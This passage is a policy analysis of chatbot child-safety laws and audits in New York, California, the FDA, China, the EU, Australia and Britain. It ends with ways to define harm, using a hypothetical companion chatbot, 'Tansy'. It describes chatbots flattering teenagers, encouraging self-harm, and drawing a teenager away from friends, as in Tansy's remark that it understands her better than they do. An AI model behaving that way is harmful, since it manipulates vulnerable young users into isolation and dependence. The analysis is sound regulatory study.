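New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The final text, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, so it applies to general assistants as well as companion chatbots. It bans 12 kinds of feature for users under 18. Some are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide, encouraging a child to keep secrets or producing sexually explicit material. The ban also covers flattering the user, offering personal opinions and asking about feelings the user did not raise, which are part of how chatbots ordinarily talk.

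The bill changed a good deal in the legislature. The January version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have let injured users sue. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to self-harm and the user then did so, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. That version also banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". Legislators dropped these provisions, but they extended the ban on flattery from cases where it took priority over the user's safety to all flattery. California's AB 2023 targeted only sycophancy likely to substantially impair a child's autonomy or choices.

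Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the same office can extend the list of banned features by regulation. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes the bill as written in partnership with that office. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, but the text does not define whether a violation is one reply, one user or one feature. Suppose 10,000 of Tansy's teenage users live in New York and each receives 1,000 replies a month. If one reply in 100,000 is flattering, Tansy gives 100 banned replies a month. If each reply counts as a violation, the penalties could cost Tansy's operator up to $2.5 million a month. A test of a few hundred conversations would not detect a failure rate that low.

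S9051 doesn't require a harm assessment before or after release. Tansy's operator could launch a new version without testing it, but would be liable from the first banned reply. The law therefore doesn't have to specify when a new assessment is due. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing the reply, and the attorney general must run a website for complaints.

One ban prohibits a chatbot from using what a child disclosed about health or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop Tansy from carrying despairing themes from one conversation to the next. But if read literally, the ban would also disable safeguards that rely on earlier conversations, as California's proposed deletion rule might have done.

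Business groups object mainly to the law's breadth. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that the bill would in effect eliminate AI tutors that adapt to a pupil, and could push teenagers towards foreign companion services. The final law exempts tools for research or technical assistance if they cannot respond on other topics, which might protect a narrow tutoring app but not a general assistant that a pupil uses for homework. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* identifies a conflict between the law's definition of a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18 and its requirement that the operator check everyone's age before offering a feature banned for minors. By default, an operator may accept a user's word that they are a child but needs proof that they are an adult, so adults who won't prove their age would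 get the children's version.

### The FDA and approval before sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a chatbot as a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition, and even then it does not enforce the rules on some low-risk products. A company can therefore try to avoid review by calling its chatbot a wellness aid or a companion. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that many developers do this deliberately, although people use their chatbots for mental health whatever the label. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

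In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should require for therapy chatbots. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The committee saw real benefits, especially for people in rural areas. But members wanted trials to compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list, because people on a waiting list know they are getting no help, and almost any treatment can look good by comparison. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they also wanted trials to measure how often the chatbot missed danger signs and how well patients functioned in daily life. They wanted companies to watch for changes in performance and for overuse after sale, and to give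 patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

FDA staff then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression itself, and extending it to several conditions. The committee considered each step riskier than the last. When staff asked about prescribing it to depressed children, the committee sat in silence. Law360 reported that one doctor told them, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

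Clinical trials of such systems are feasible. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that his team's chatbot, Therabot, had improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. Staff monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary, so the trial is weaker evidence about chatbots that people use unsupervised. At the same meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental-health treatment.

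Frequent updates are hard to handle in a system that approves products before sale. The FDA's main tool for them is a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. If Tansy were a medical device, its operator might get approval in advance for retraining it on longer conversations, but adding a diagnostic function would need a new application. The plan doesn't solve the problem of a therapy chatbot built on another company's model, because that company may change the model at any time.

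FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released in August 2026, asks for ideas on regulating these devices. It ranks risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Formal policy could be months or years away.

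Alison Darcy, who founded the mental-health chatbot company Woebot, describes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' collection what this standard of oversight requires. Woebot had a safety committee with a paid outside physician, a doctoral-level head of device safety and a large support staff. It had to report the most serious incidents within 24 hours of learning of them. More than 1.5 million people used the chatbot, and the company detected no serious adverse events. Darcy supports such oversight but warns that if it is too slow and expensive, companies may prefer to act as if the rules did not apply to them, which is easy to do by labeling their chatbots as wellness products.

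### China's filing rule

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate human personality in continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect about three months later, on 15 July. These services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotional reactions or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

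The rules also require recurring assessments. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that a provider must assess safety and file a report with the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. User counts are easy to check, and a fault in a bigger service can hurt more people. But Tansy, with 2 million monthly users, would have passed both thresholds long before its faulty March update, so neither launch nor growth would have prompted an assessment of that update.

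The argument from public accountability applies less well to China, where the Cyberspace Administration also polices political speech online. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security among the measures' aims. A regulator that oversees both chatbot safety and political speech may use safety filings for purposes unrelated to users' welfare.

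### Congress

The best-known chatbot bill in the US Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to verify users' ages, but it would not require a recurring safety assessment. A year later, LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the states were still acting without a federal law.

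The GUARD Act's reach would depend on its definition of a companion, which is based on a chatbot's design. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes chatbots designed for companionship from general-purpose ones that people use that way. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could therefore argue that its product falls outside the definition, even if many teenagers confide in it.

### Objections and replies

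American law limits how far a state may regulate speech, and a chatbot's output is text. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies showed at best a correlation with very small effects, which the court found too weak to justify restricting speech based on its content. New York's ban on chatbots giving "personal opinions" to 17-year-olds looks vulnerable to the same reasoning. Supporters can reply that the law regulates product design, and the judge in the Setzer case let a product claim go ahead. They can also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites. That ruling supports limits on sexual content, but it depended on the state's power to keep such material from children, and no court has recognised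 a similar power over flattery. If a court struck down the ban on opinions, S9051 provides that the rest of the law would survive, including the ban on promoting suicide.

Vague wording makes this problem worse. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can clarify the terms by regulation, but companies had only nine weeks between the law's signing and its start date.

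Federal law could also override what the states have done. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and an executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge their AI laws in court. The order cannot override state laws without an act of Congress or a court ruling, and it excluded child-safety laws from the override it asked Congress to pass. FDA approval can also limit the use of state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the agency's most demanding form of approval blocks most state-law suits over a device's safety. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned the FDA's committee that companies might use an authorisation to avoid such suits. A strict federal standard could therefore leave injured users with fewer remedies than they have now.

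The numbers in these rules are also hard to justify, though some rules, such as a ban on encouraging suicide, don't need one. None of the published texts explains why a chatbot may remember a child's worries for 12 hours but not 24, or why China's second assessment is due at 100,000 monthly users. The usual reply is that any workable line is somewhat arbitrary, as a drinking age is, and that a regulator can move it when evidence arrives. This is reasonable for a filing threshold, where a mistake means some paperwork, but less convincing for the memory rule, where a mistake could disable a safeguard.

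The shortage of technical staff may be the hardest objection to answer. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre and wants stricter rules, told the FDA's committee that evaluating systems that change constantly is nearly impossible, especially for an agency with limited resources. Two speakers from MIT proposed requiring companies to give outside researchers, clinicians and patients access for testing, so that the agency would not have to do all the work. Jacobson suggested that developers test their own systems continuously while the FDA audits how they do it. That would need far fewer government staff, but the companies would again produce the evidence about their own products.

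## The case for combining legal duties, company methods and outside audits

Jacobson suggested to the FDA's committee that companies test continuously while the agency audits how they do it, which is a form of co-regulation. Its supporters agree with one side of the dispute that companies know the most about their own chatbots, and with the other that companies have too much at stake to decide alone how much harm is tolerable.

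### The theory

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes one version, called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes safety rules to fit its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back as too lax. The company's compliance staff then check that the rules are followed, and breaking one is an offence. For example, Tansy's operator might propose that Tansy give a crisis referral in at least 95 percent of long test conversations. Once the agency had approved that figure, a score of 94 percent would break the law. A rival with a different product could have a different figure.

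Ayres and Braithwaite combined this with a ladder of sanctions that starts with persuasion and ends with the loss of a licence. They expected most companies to cooperate on the lower rungs because of the harsher sanctions above them. They also worried that a regulator who deals with the same few companies every year would adopt the companies' point of view. To counter this, they proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue. They conceded that the scheme is expensive, since the agency has to read a separate rulebook for every company.

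In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that the choice between this kind of rule and the alternatives depends on how much companies differ and how easily a regulator can measure the result. If companies are alike, the regulator can prescribe one technology. If harm is easy to measure, the regulator can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. Where companies differ and harm is hard to measure, the best remaining option is to require each company to plan. Their examples included food plants, which must work out where contamination can enter, set limits at those points and keep records.

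Chatbots only partly fit this description. A homework assistant and a romantic companion pose different hazards, and nobody has an easy way to measure emotional dependence. But an operator can test crisis referral fairly easily, so by Coglianese and Lazer's criteria a performance standard would suit crisis referral better. Their argument also assumes that the regulator can tell a serious plan from a superficial one.

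Frequent updates are another reason to check the process. Suppose Tansy has a fault for ten weeks before an update happens to remove it. An inspector who tests Tansy on one day every two years has about a one in ten chance of seeing the fault. An auditor who reads the operator's test results for every update could find it whenever it occurred, if the operator ran the right tests.

### What Adam's Law requires

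Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. The Senate had passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the office of Sen. Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill. Earlier California bills had repeatedly lost their audit requirements before passage, and as of July 2026 the state had enacted no such requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

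Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, agree with TechNet that the law covers some general assistants, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do. An operator that excludes children only has to check ages and publish how it does so, and the other duties apply to operators that allow children.

From 1 July 2027, such an operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires a summary of the results for each "covered harm", the statute's term for the injuries it addresses. The operator must also describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and name any outside experts who helped design new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots.

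The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" any risk to children that the assessment identified. Tansy's retrained version still failed to give a referral in 6 percent of long test conversations. The law sets no numerical limit, so the operator has to judge first whether that rate is acceptable, and a court may eventually make its own judgement.

The legislature set some requirements itself rather than leaving them to this process. By default, a child's account has no memory of past conversations, no push notifications and a limit of two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct, including simulated romance, excessive flattery and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The definition of memory excludes information needed for the child's safety, so a safeguard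 that combines warning signs from several conversations can keep working. This is less certain under New York's law.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If 20,000 of Tansy's teenage users lived in California, one negligent violation affecting all of them could cost the operator $100 million. Families can sue over harm from failures in the crisis protocol, default settings and conduct rules, but not over a skipped assessment or audit.

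An incident does not trigger a new assessment. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. An August draft would also have required the operator to report the case to local authorities and the attorney general within 12 hours.

### How the yearly assessment disappeared

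The June 2026 draft of California's SB 1119 required a yearly assessment covering the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities, relevant research and "empirical data from actual use". The marked-up drafts on CalMatters show that legislators struck out "annually" and all five items, and LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) dates the amendment to 17 August. The same amendment replaced yearly audits with audits every two years and dropped the requirement that the attorney general certify the auditors.

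On 28 August, three days before the final votes, legislators made further changes:

| Subject | Draft of 17 August | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots already on the market | Assessment due by 1 July 2027 | Assessment due only before the next substantial modification |
| Basic duty | Ensure that the chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of harm to children | Reasonably mitigate the risks that the assessment identifies |
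| First audit | By 1 July 2027 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Extra audit | Before every substantial modification | Only if the operator's assessment shows increased risk to children |
| Small operators | No exemption | No audit before 2032 if revenue is under $500 million |
| Full audit report | Auditor sends it to the attorney general | Operator keeps it and sends a summary |

Dropping the yearly date is defensible, since a yearly assessment misses most versions of a chatbot that changes every three weeks. But the legislature could have kept both triggers, as Britain does. If an operator doesn't change its chatbot, the chatbot may now never need an assessment, even if its users become much younger. Operators also no longer have to include data from actual use, so they can base the whole assessment on tests.

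The change to the extra audit is harder to judge. Requiring an outside audit before every substantial modification could have stopped a company from fixing faults quickly. Under the final rule, however, whether an outsider examines an update depends on the operator's own finding. Tansy's faulty March update would have needed an extra audit only if the operator had treated it as substantial, assessed it, and concluded that it made Tansy more dangerous. An operator that reached that conclusion would probably fix the update instead of paying for an audit.

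### Which audit section applies

Adam's Law contains two versions of section 21814. One applies if AB 1405, a separate act on AI auditors, "is chaptered" (entered among the state's statutes) and takes effect by 1 January 2027. Otherwise, the other applies.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the act became Chapter 178 on 9 September 2026. Under California's constitution, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January that falls at least 90 days after its enactment. Ninety days from 9 September is 8 December, so AB 1405 takes effect on 1 January 2027, although most of its duties begin in 2029. Because the act takes effect on that date, the version of section 21814 written to work with it applies.

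Both versions have the same audit timetable, exemption for small operators and rules on who sees the report, but their rules for auditors differ. The version that lapses would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. It would also have barred financial ties between auditor and operator, and any fee that depended on the result. The version that applies leaves these matters to AB 1405.

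AB 1405 has its own independence rules, and some are stricter. Auditors may not audit their own work or have a relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An audit firm may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. In the report, the auditor must propose remedies for each deficiency where appropriate and disclose anything the auditor could not examine. But the auditor does not sign under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 also does not expressly ban fees that depend on the result, although its general rule on objectivity probably rules them out. An auditor may take a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, because legislators removed a 12-month waiting period.

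AB 1405's independence rules apply to registered auditors, but the state does not have to start issuing registration numbers until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first audits under Adam's Law. An operator that finishes its audit in 2028 may therefore use an auditor whom AB 1405 does not yet bind, and the equivalent rules in Adam's Law will no longer apply. The auditor must still be an "independent third-party", but no detailed rule defines independence for that first round. An accountancy firm would, however, have to follow its profession's standards.

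### Who sees the report

The auditor may see all documents reasonably necessary for the audit, though the operator can require the auditor to read them on the operator's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the law, and describes how the operator tested its mitigations. Only the operator automatically receives the full report.

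The operator must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days. The operator writes this summary itself, and one of its officers attests that it is accurate. The operator must also post a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause", but the operator may redact trade secrets, and the attorney general must keep the report confidential.

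The public would have learned more from the 17 August draft, which required operators to publish the full report with limited redactions and let researchers apply for data from the audits. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), an earlier ballot measure that OpenAI itself launched with Common Sense Media and later halted, would have given the state more information by sending it companies' audit reports. Legislators justified the secrecy as protecting companies' proprietary information, and it may also make companies franker with their auditors. But it departs from Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for a regulator that grows too close to industry, because outside groups see less than the attorney general, who sees less than the operator.

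### Dates for a large and a small operator

Suppose a large operator has annual revenue of $5 billion and receives each audit report on the last permitted day. Tansy's operator has revenue of $120 million. Both operators let children use their chatbots, which are on the market before 2027.

| Date | Large operator | Tansy's operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Duty to determine users' ages, or treat all users as children, begins | Same |
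| 1 July 2027 | Child protections begin; assessment due before each later substantial modification | Same |
| 1 January 2028 | First test of whether children and parents can find and use the safety features | Same |
| 1 January 2029 | First audit | Exempt |
| Mid-February 2029 | Summary to the attorney general | Exempt |
| 1 April 2029 | Summary on the website | Exempt |
| 1 January 2031 | Second audit | Exempt |
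| 1 January 2032 | No audit due until 2033 | Exemption ends; first audit due |

The text gives Tansy's operator no grace period in 2032. The original deadline will have passed three years earlier, so on a literal reading the operator needs a finished audit on the day the exemption ends. If its revenue reached $500 million in 2029, the operator would lose the exemption sooner, and the audit duty would apply from 1 January 2030.

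Between July 2027 and January 2032, Tansy's operator would release about 78 versions without an audit under this law. It would still have to assess the substantial modifications, but it would not have to publish those assessments or send them to anyone, so they could stay in its files unless a prosecutor investigated or a family sued. The exemption addresses the startups' complaint about the cost of audits, but it also excuses the companies that liability constrains least.

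### Auditors, verifiers and yearly counts

In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or professional rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quotes the letter, concluded that the main obstacle to earlier audit bills was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standard. AB 1405 and SB 813, both signed on 9 September, are California's attempt to create that framework.

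AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. An auditor must list its credentials, describe its procedures and give the basis for any claims about their accuracy. Registration involves no examination, and the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse registered auditors. The state can remove auditors who break the rules, and auditing firms may not punish employees who report violations. The registry will help companies find auditors and help the public complain about them, but it will not show which auditors are good.

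GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets out how California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, and applicants must show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. Companies don't have to hire one of these auditors, but those that do get some help in court. In a suit over harm from AI, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A company could therefore use the audit as evidence of care, though a plaintiff could still argue that it missed the fault.

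The original plan was more ambitious. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported SB 813, described a system in which the state sets desired outcomes and accredited experts verify that AI systems achieve them. A seven-member commission would have published the standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise for every use of AI, from health care to finance, and the final act has no commission. The agency will instead convene working groups to help identify standards. California has thus provided for outside checks before deciding what outcomes AI systems should achieve. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against defined expectations, but still considers the two acts a first step towards more mandatory audits.

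The only yearly duty is SB 243's report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains. Operators, including Tansy's, must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The count will be hard to interpret because referrals rise both when more users are in distress and when the chatbot gets better at noticing distress, so an increase could mean the chatbot has become more dangerous or safer.

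Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special rules for children, including the reminder every three hours to take a break and the safeguards against sexually explicit images. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027, while the replacements begin on 1 July. Read literally, the two laws leave children without either set of rules for six months. SB 243's suicide protocol, which protects users of all ages, remains in force throughout.

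### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act includes the yearly cycle that California dropped. Once the European Commission designates a very large platform or search engine, the company must assess its "systemic risks" every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and serious harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. The company must then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigations.

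The company pays an independent auditor to check compliance at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has one month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so. It must publish the risk assessment, the mitigations and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit, though it may redact confidential material. The Commission receives the full documents and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

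The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, well above the threshold of 45 million. The duties begin four months after a company receives notice of its designation, so OpenAI's first risk assessment is due around the end of December 2026. Its first audit should follow within a year, but the public may not see the results until about March 2028. The first platforms took about as long, from designation in April 2023 to published audits in November 2024.

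It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover, because the act has no category for chatbots. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. This describes ChatGPT when it searches the web, but not obviously when it answers a user's questions about a failing marriage from its training alone. The act's other category, online platforms, covers services that store users' content and spread it to the public, which ChatGPT does not do in a private conversation.

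The act could also be read more broadly. Users type everything into the same box, and the software often decides whether to search. The act requires a company to assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", including algorithms, and the same model writes ChatGPT's answers with or without a search. On this reading, OpenAI would have to examine the model's general tendencies, such as flattery, at least where they affect search answers. The act's wording clearly supports covering search, but a court could reject the argument that it also covers ordinary conversation. This matters for harm assessment because someone confiding in a chatbot usually doesn't need a web search.

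Tansy, with 2 million monthly users worldwide, falls far below the threshold. The European cycle is therefore stricter than California's for the largest services but does not apply to small companion products.

### Codes in Australia and Britain

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, trade associations propose codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online-safety regulator, registers a code only if it adequately protects the community. If it does not, the commissioner can impose a standard instead. In 2023 the commissioner refused two codes on illegal material, and in 2024 she wrote binding standards to replace them. This arrangement is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that a whole industry writes the rules together.

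In September 2025 the commissioner registered codes that cover AI companions, and the relevant parts took effect on 9 March 2026. Operators must keep children away from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and may have to check users' ages to do so. Breaches can cost up to A$49.5 million. The codes deal with harmful content, so a chatbot could comply while gradually drawing a teenager away from friends, provided it said nothing explicit.

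In Britain the regulator, Ofcom, writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. A company that adopts the measures in these codes counts as having met the corresponding duties under the Act. It may use other measures if it records them and can show that they meet the same duties. Ofcom can order a report from an outside expert at the company's expense, but Britain has no routine yearly audit.

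The main problem with the British law has been which chatbots it covers. Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that the act applies to a chatbot if users can share its output or their own custom characters with one another, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot that only talks privately with one user can meet none of these conditions. If Tansy let users publish characters for others to talk to, its operator would have to assess the service and could rely on Ofcom's codes. Without that feature, the act might not cover the same conversations. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Those duties would still not cover emotional dependence, which is not illegal content.

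## Can harm to users be defined precisely enough for a standard?

A standard that covered emotional dependence would first have to define it, and there are three ways to define harm to a chatbot's users.

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a chatbot called Tansy for three hours every night. Tansy tells her that it understands her better than her friends do, she gradually stops seeing them, and a hospital later treats her for self-harm. A standard that defines harm by outcome would count her injury, as it would a psychotic episode or a loss of money. One that defines harm by the chatbot's behaviour would count Tansy's remark about her friends, and also replies that encourage self-harm, affirm a delusion or discourage users from taking a break. One that defines harm by risk factor would count her isolation or her dependence on Tansy, because either may lead to injury later.

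People ultimately care about outcomes, and hospitals and banks record some of them, but an operator rarely sees those records. A chatbot's behaviour, like other hazards, is easier to count, but a bad reply may hurt nobody. A questionnaire can detect a risk factor before any injury, but many people with high scores never come to harm, and some were lonely before they started using the chatbot.

### The four parts of "covered harm"

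Adam's Law uses all three approaches. Its list of 14 kinds of conduct defines behaviours, and its daily time limit targets a risk factor, heavy use. But the risk assessment and the duty to mitigate both depend on "covered harm", which is mainly a definition by outcome. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the child's use of the chatbot must have caused the harm, and the harm must fit one of four descriptions:

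| Type of harm | What the law adds | Where an assessor can look for its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or financial | Reasonably foreseeable | Medical and financial records |
| Psychological or emotional | Severe, reasonably foreseeable, and "to a reasonable child" | Jury instructions and clinical practice, by analogy |
| Intrusion on privacy | Highly offensive, and against rights in state or federal law | Privacy law |
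| Discrimination | Adverse, and in violation of state or federal law | Discrimination law |

Suicide and self-harm are physical harms, so the most serious cases do not depend on the difficult wording about emotions. Physical harm does not have to be severe to count.

For emotional harm, "severe" excludes ordinary upset and "reasonably foreseeable" excludes unpredictable reactions. "Reasonable child" is harder to apply. The law defines a child as anyone under 18, and a ghost story that terrifies a six-year-old may bore a 17-year-old. It is also unclear whether the reasonable child can have depression. If not, an operator could disregard severe emotional harm that only depressed children would suffer, although they may be the users most at risk. The assessment items on age groups and known vulnerabilities, which legislators struck out in August, would have made it hard to defend reading the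 term that way.

### Is "severe" emotional harm too subjective?

In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter sent in April, the California Chamber of Commerce and four other business groups accepted the other three categories as workable because companies already know the legal standards behind them. The groups suggested tying privacy and discrimination to existing law, and the final text does so. They objected to the emotional category because auditors, courts and developers would have to guess how a hypothetical child would react. They considered "severe" highly subjective because children's resilience varies with their age, needs and support at home.

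A court ruling from the previous month gives the objection some weight. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed an injunction against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, an earlier law on online services that children are likely to use. The court found the terms "materially detrimental", "best interests" and "well-being" unconstitutionally vague (Marmor, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*). Similar laws in other states use the same terms. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, the court thought it unclear whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings would count. California had offered examples such as sexual exploitation and recommending illegal drugs, but the court called these "extreme examples at the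 margins", as Legal Newsline reports, so they did not help a business with ordinary cases.

The ruling does not invalidate every child-safety rule. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, a privacy group's account of the case, points out that the court rejected particular terms. California's Senate Judiciary Committee thought SB 1119's advertising rules would avoid the problem because they were "clearly stated prohibitions" and did not depend on possible detriment to a child. By the same reasoning, the ban on encouraging self-harm is safer from legal challenge than the definition of emotional harm, and the ban on "excessive praise" is somewhere in between.

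Supporters of the definition can reply that juries already judge emotional harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1604. Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* (2025), a standard jury instruction, distress is severe only if it is so great or lasts so long that "no reasonable person in a civilized society should be expected to bear it". The plaintiff need not show physical injury. A separate instruction for negligence cases, which Justia publishes, treats distress as serious if an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with it. Adam's Law uses the same term, "serious emotional distress", as the threshold when a family sues over emotional harm, so its wording has a legal history that "materially detrimental" lacked.

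But a jury assesses distress after the fact, in one person whose story it has heard, while Tansy's operator has to assess the risk before release for 200,000 teenagers it doesn't know. Neither instruction sets how likely severe distress must be before the operator has to act. The instructions also concern distress, which a boy who contentedly gives up his friends for Tansy may not feel.

### How clinicians judge harm

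Clinicians have a partial answer to both problems, because they follow patients over time and ask about more than distress. In *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, Steenstra and Bickmore (2025) tried to adapt clinical methods to chatbots that act as therapists. They drafted a list of risks from psychotherapy research, interviewed ten psychology professionals and a healthcare malpractice lawyer, and then linked the list to the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual for mental disorders, and to existing checklists of therapy's negative effects.

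One taxonomy separates immediate from potential risk. An immediate risk is one that calls for urgent action, such as when a user states a plan for suicide and has the means to carry it out. The assessor looks for such risks in the conversation and checks whether the chatbot recognises them and responds correctly, for example by directing the user to emergency help and alerting a human supervisor.

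Potential risks are signs that a user may be getting worse. The taxonomy groups them into worsening or new symptoms, feeling overwhelmed, damage to the relationship with the chatbot (which includes over-dependence), and withdrawal from treatment. An assessor scores factors such as hopelessness from 1 to 10 and compares each score with the same user's starting point. Steenstra and Bickmore suggest that a change of more than one point could deserve attention, but leave tested thresholds to later work. The method would flag a Tansy user whose hopelessness rose from 4 to 7 over a month, but not one who had scored 7 throughout, even though both now feel equally hopeless.

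Comparing each user with their earlier self removes the need to find a typical child. But it does not show that the chatbot caused a change, since the user may have had a bad month at school. The taxonomy also covers therapy, where patient and therapist have usually agreed on goals, whereas many Tansy users want only company.

The experts warned that distress alone is a poor measure of harm even in therapy, because patients often feel worse before they feel better. They distinguished this expected discomfort from the harm caused by a therapist's mistakes, such as feeling misunderstood or, at the extreme, a greater risk of suicide. Some harm emerges only later, as the patient broods over a session. Clinicians have not agreed on what counts as harm, and published estimates of unwanted effects in psychotherapy range from 3 percent to over 50 percent, depending on the definition and method. Clinical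 tools can measure emotional harm, but a standard would have to specify the tool and the cut-off.

### Defining harm by what the chatbot does

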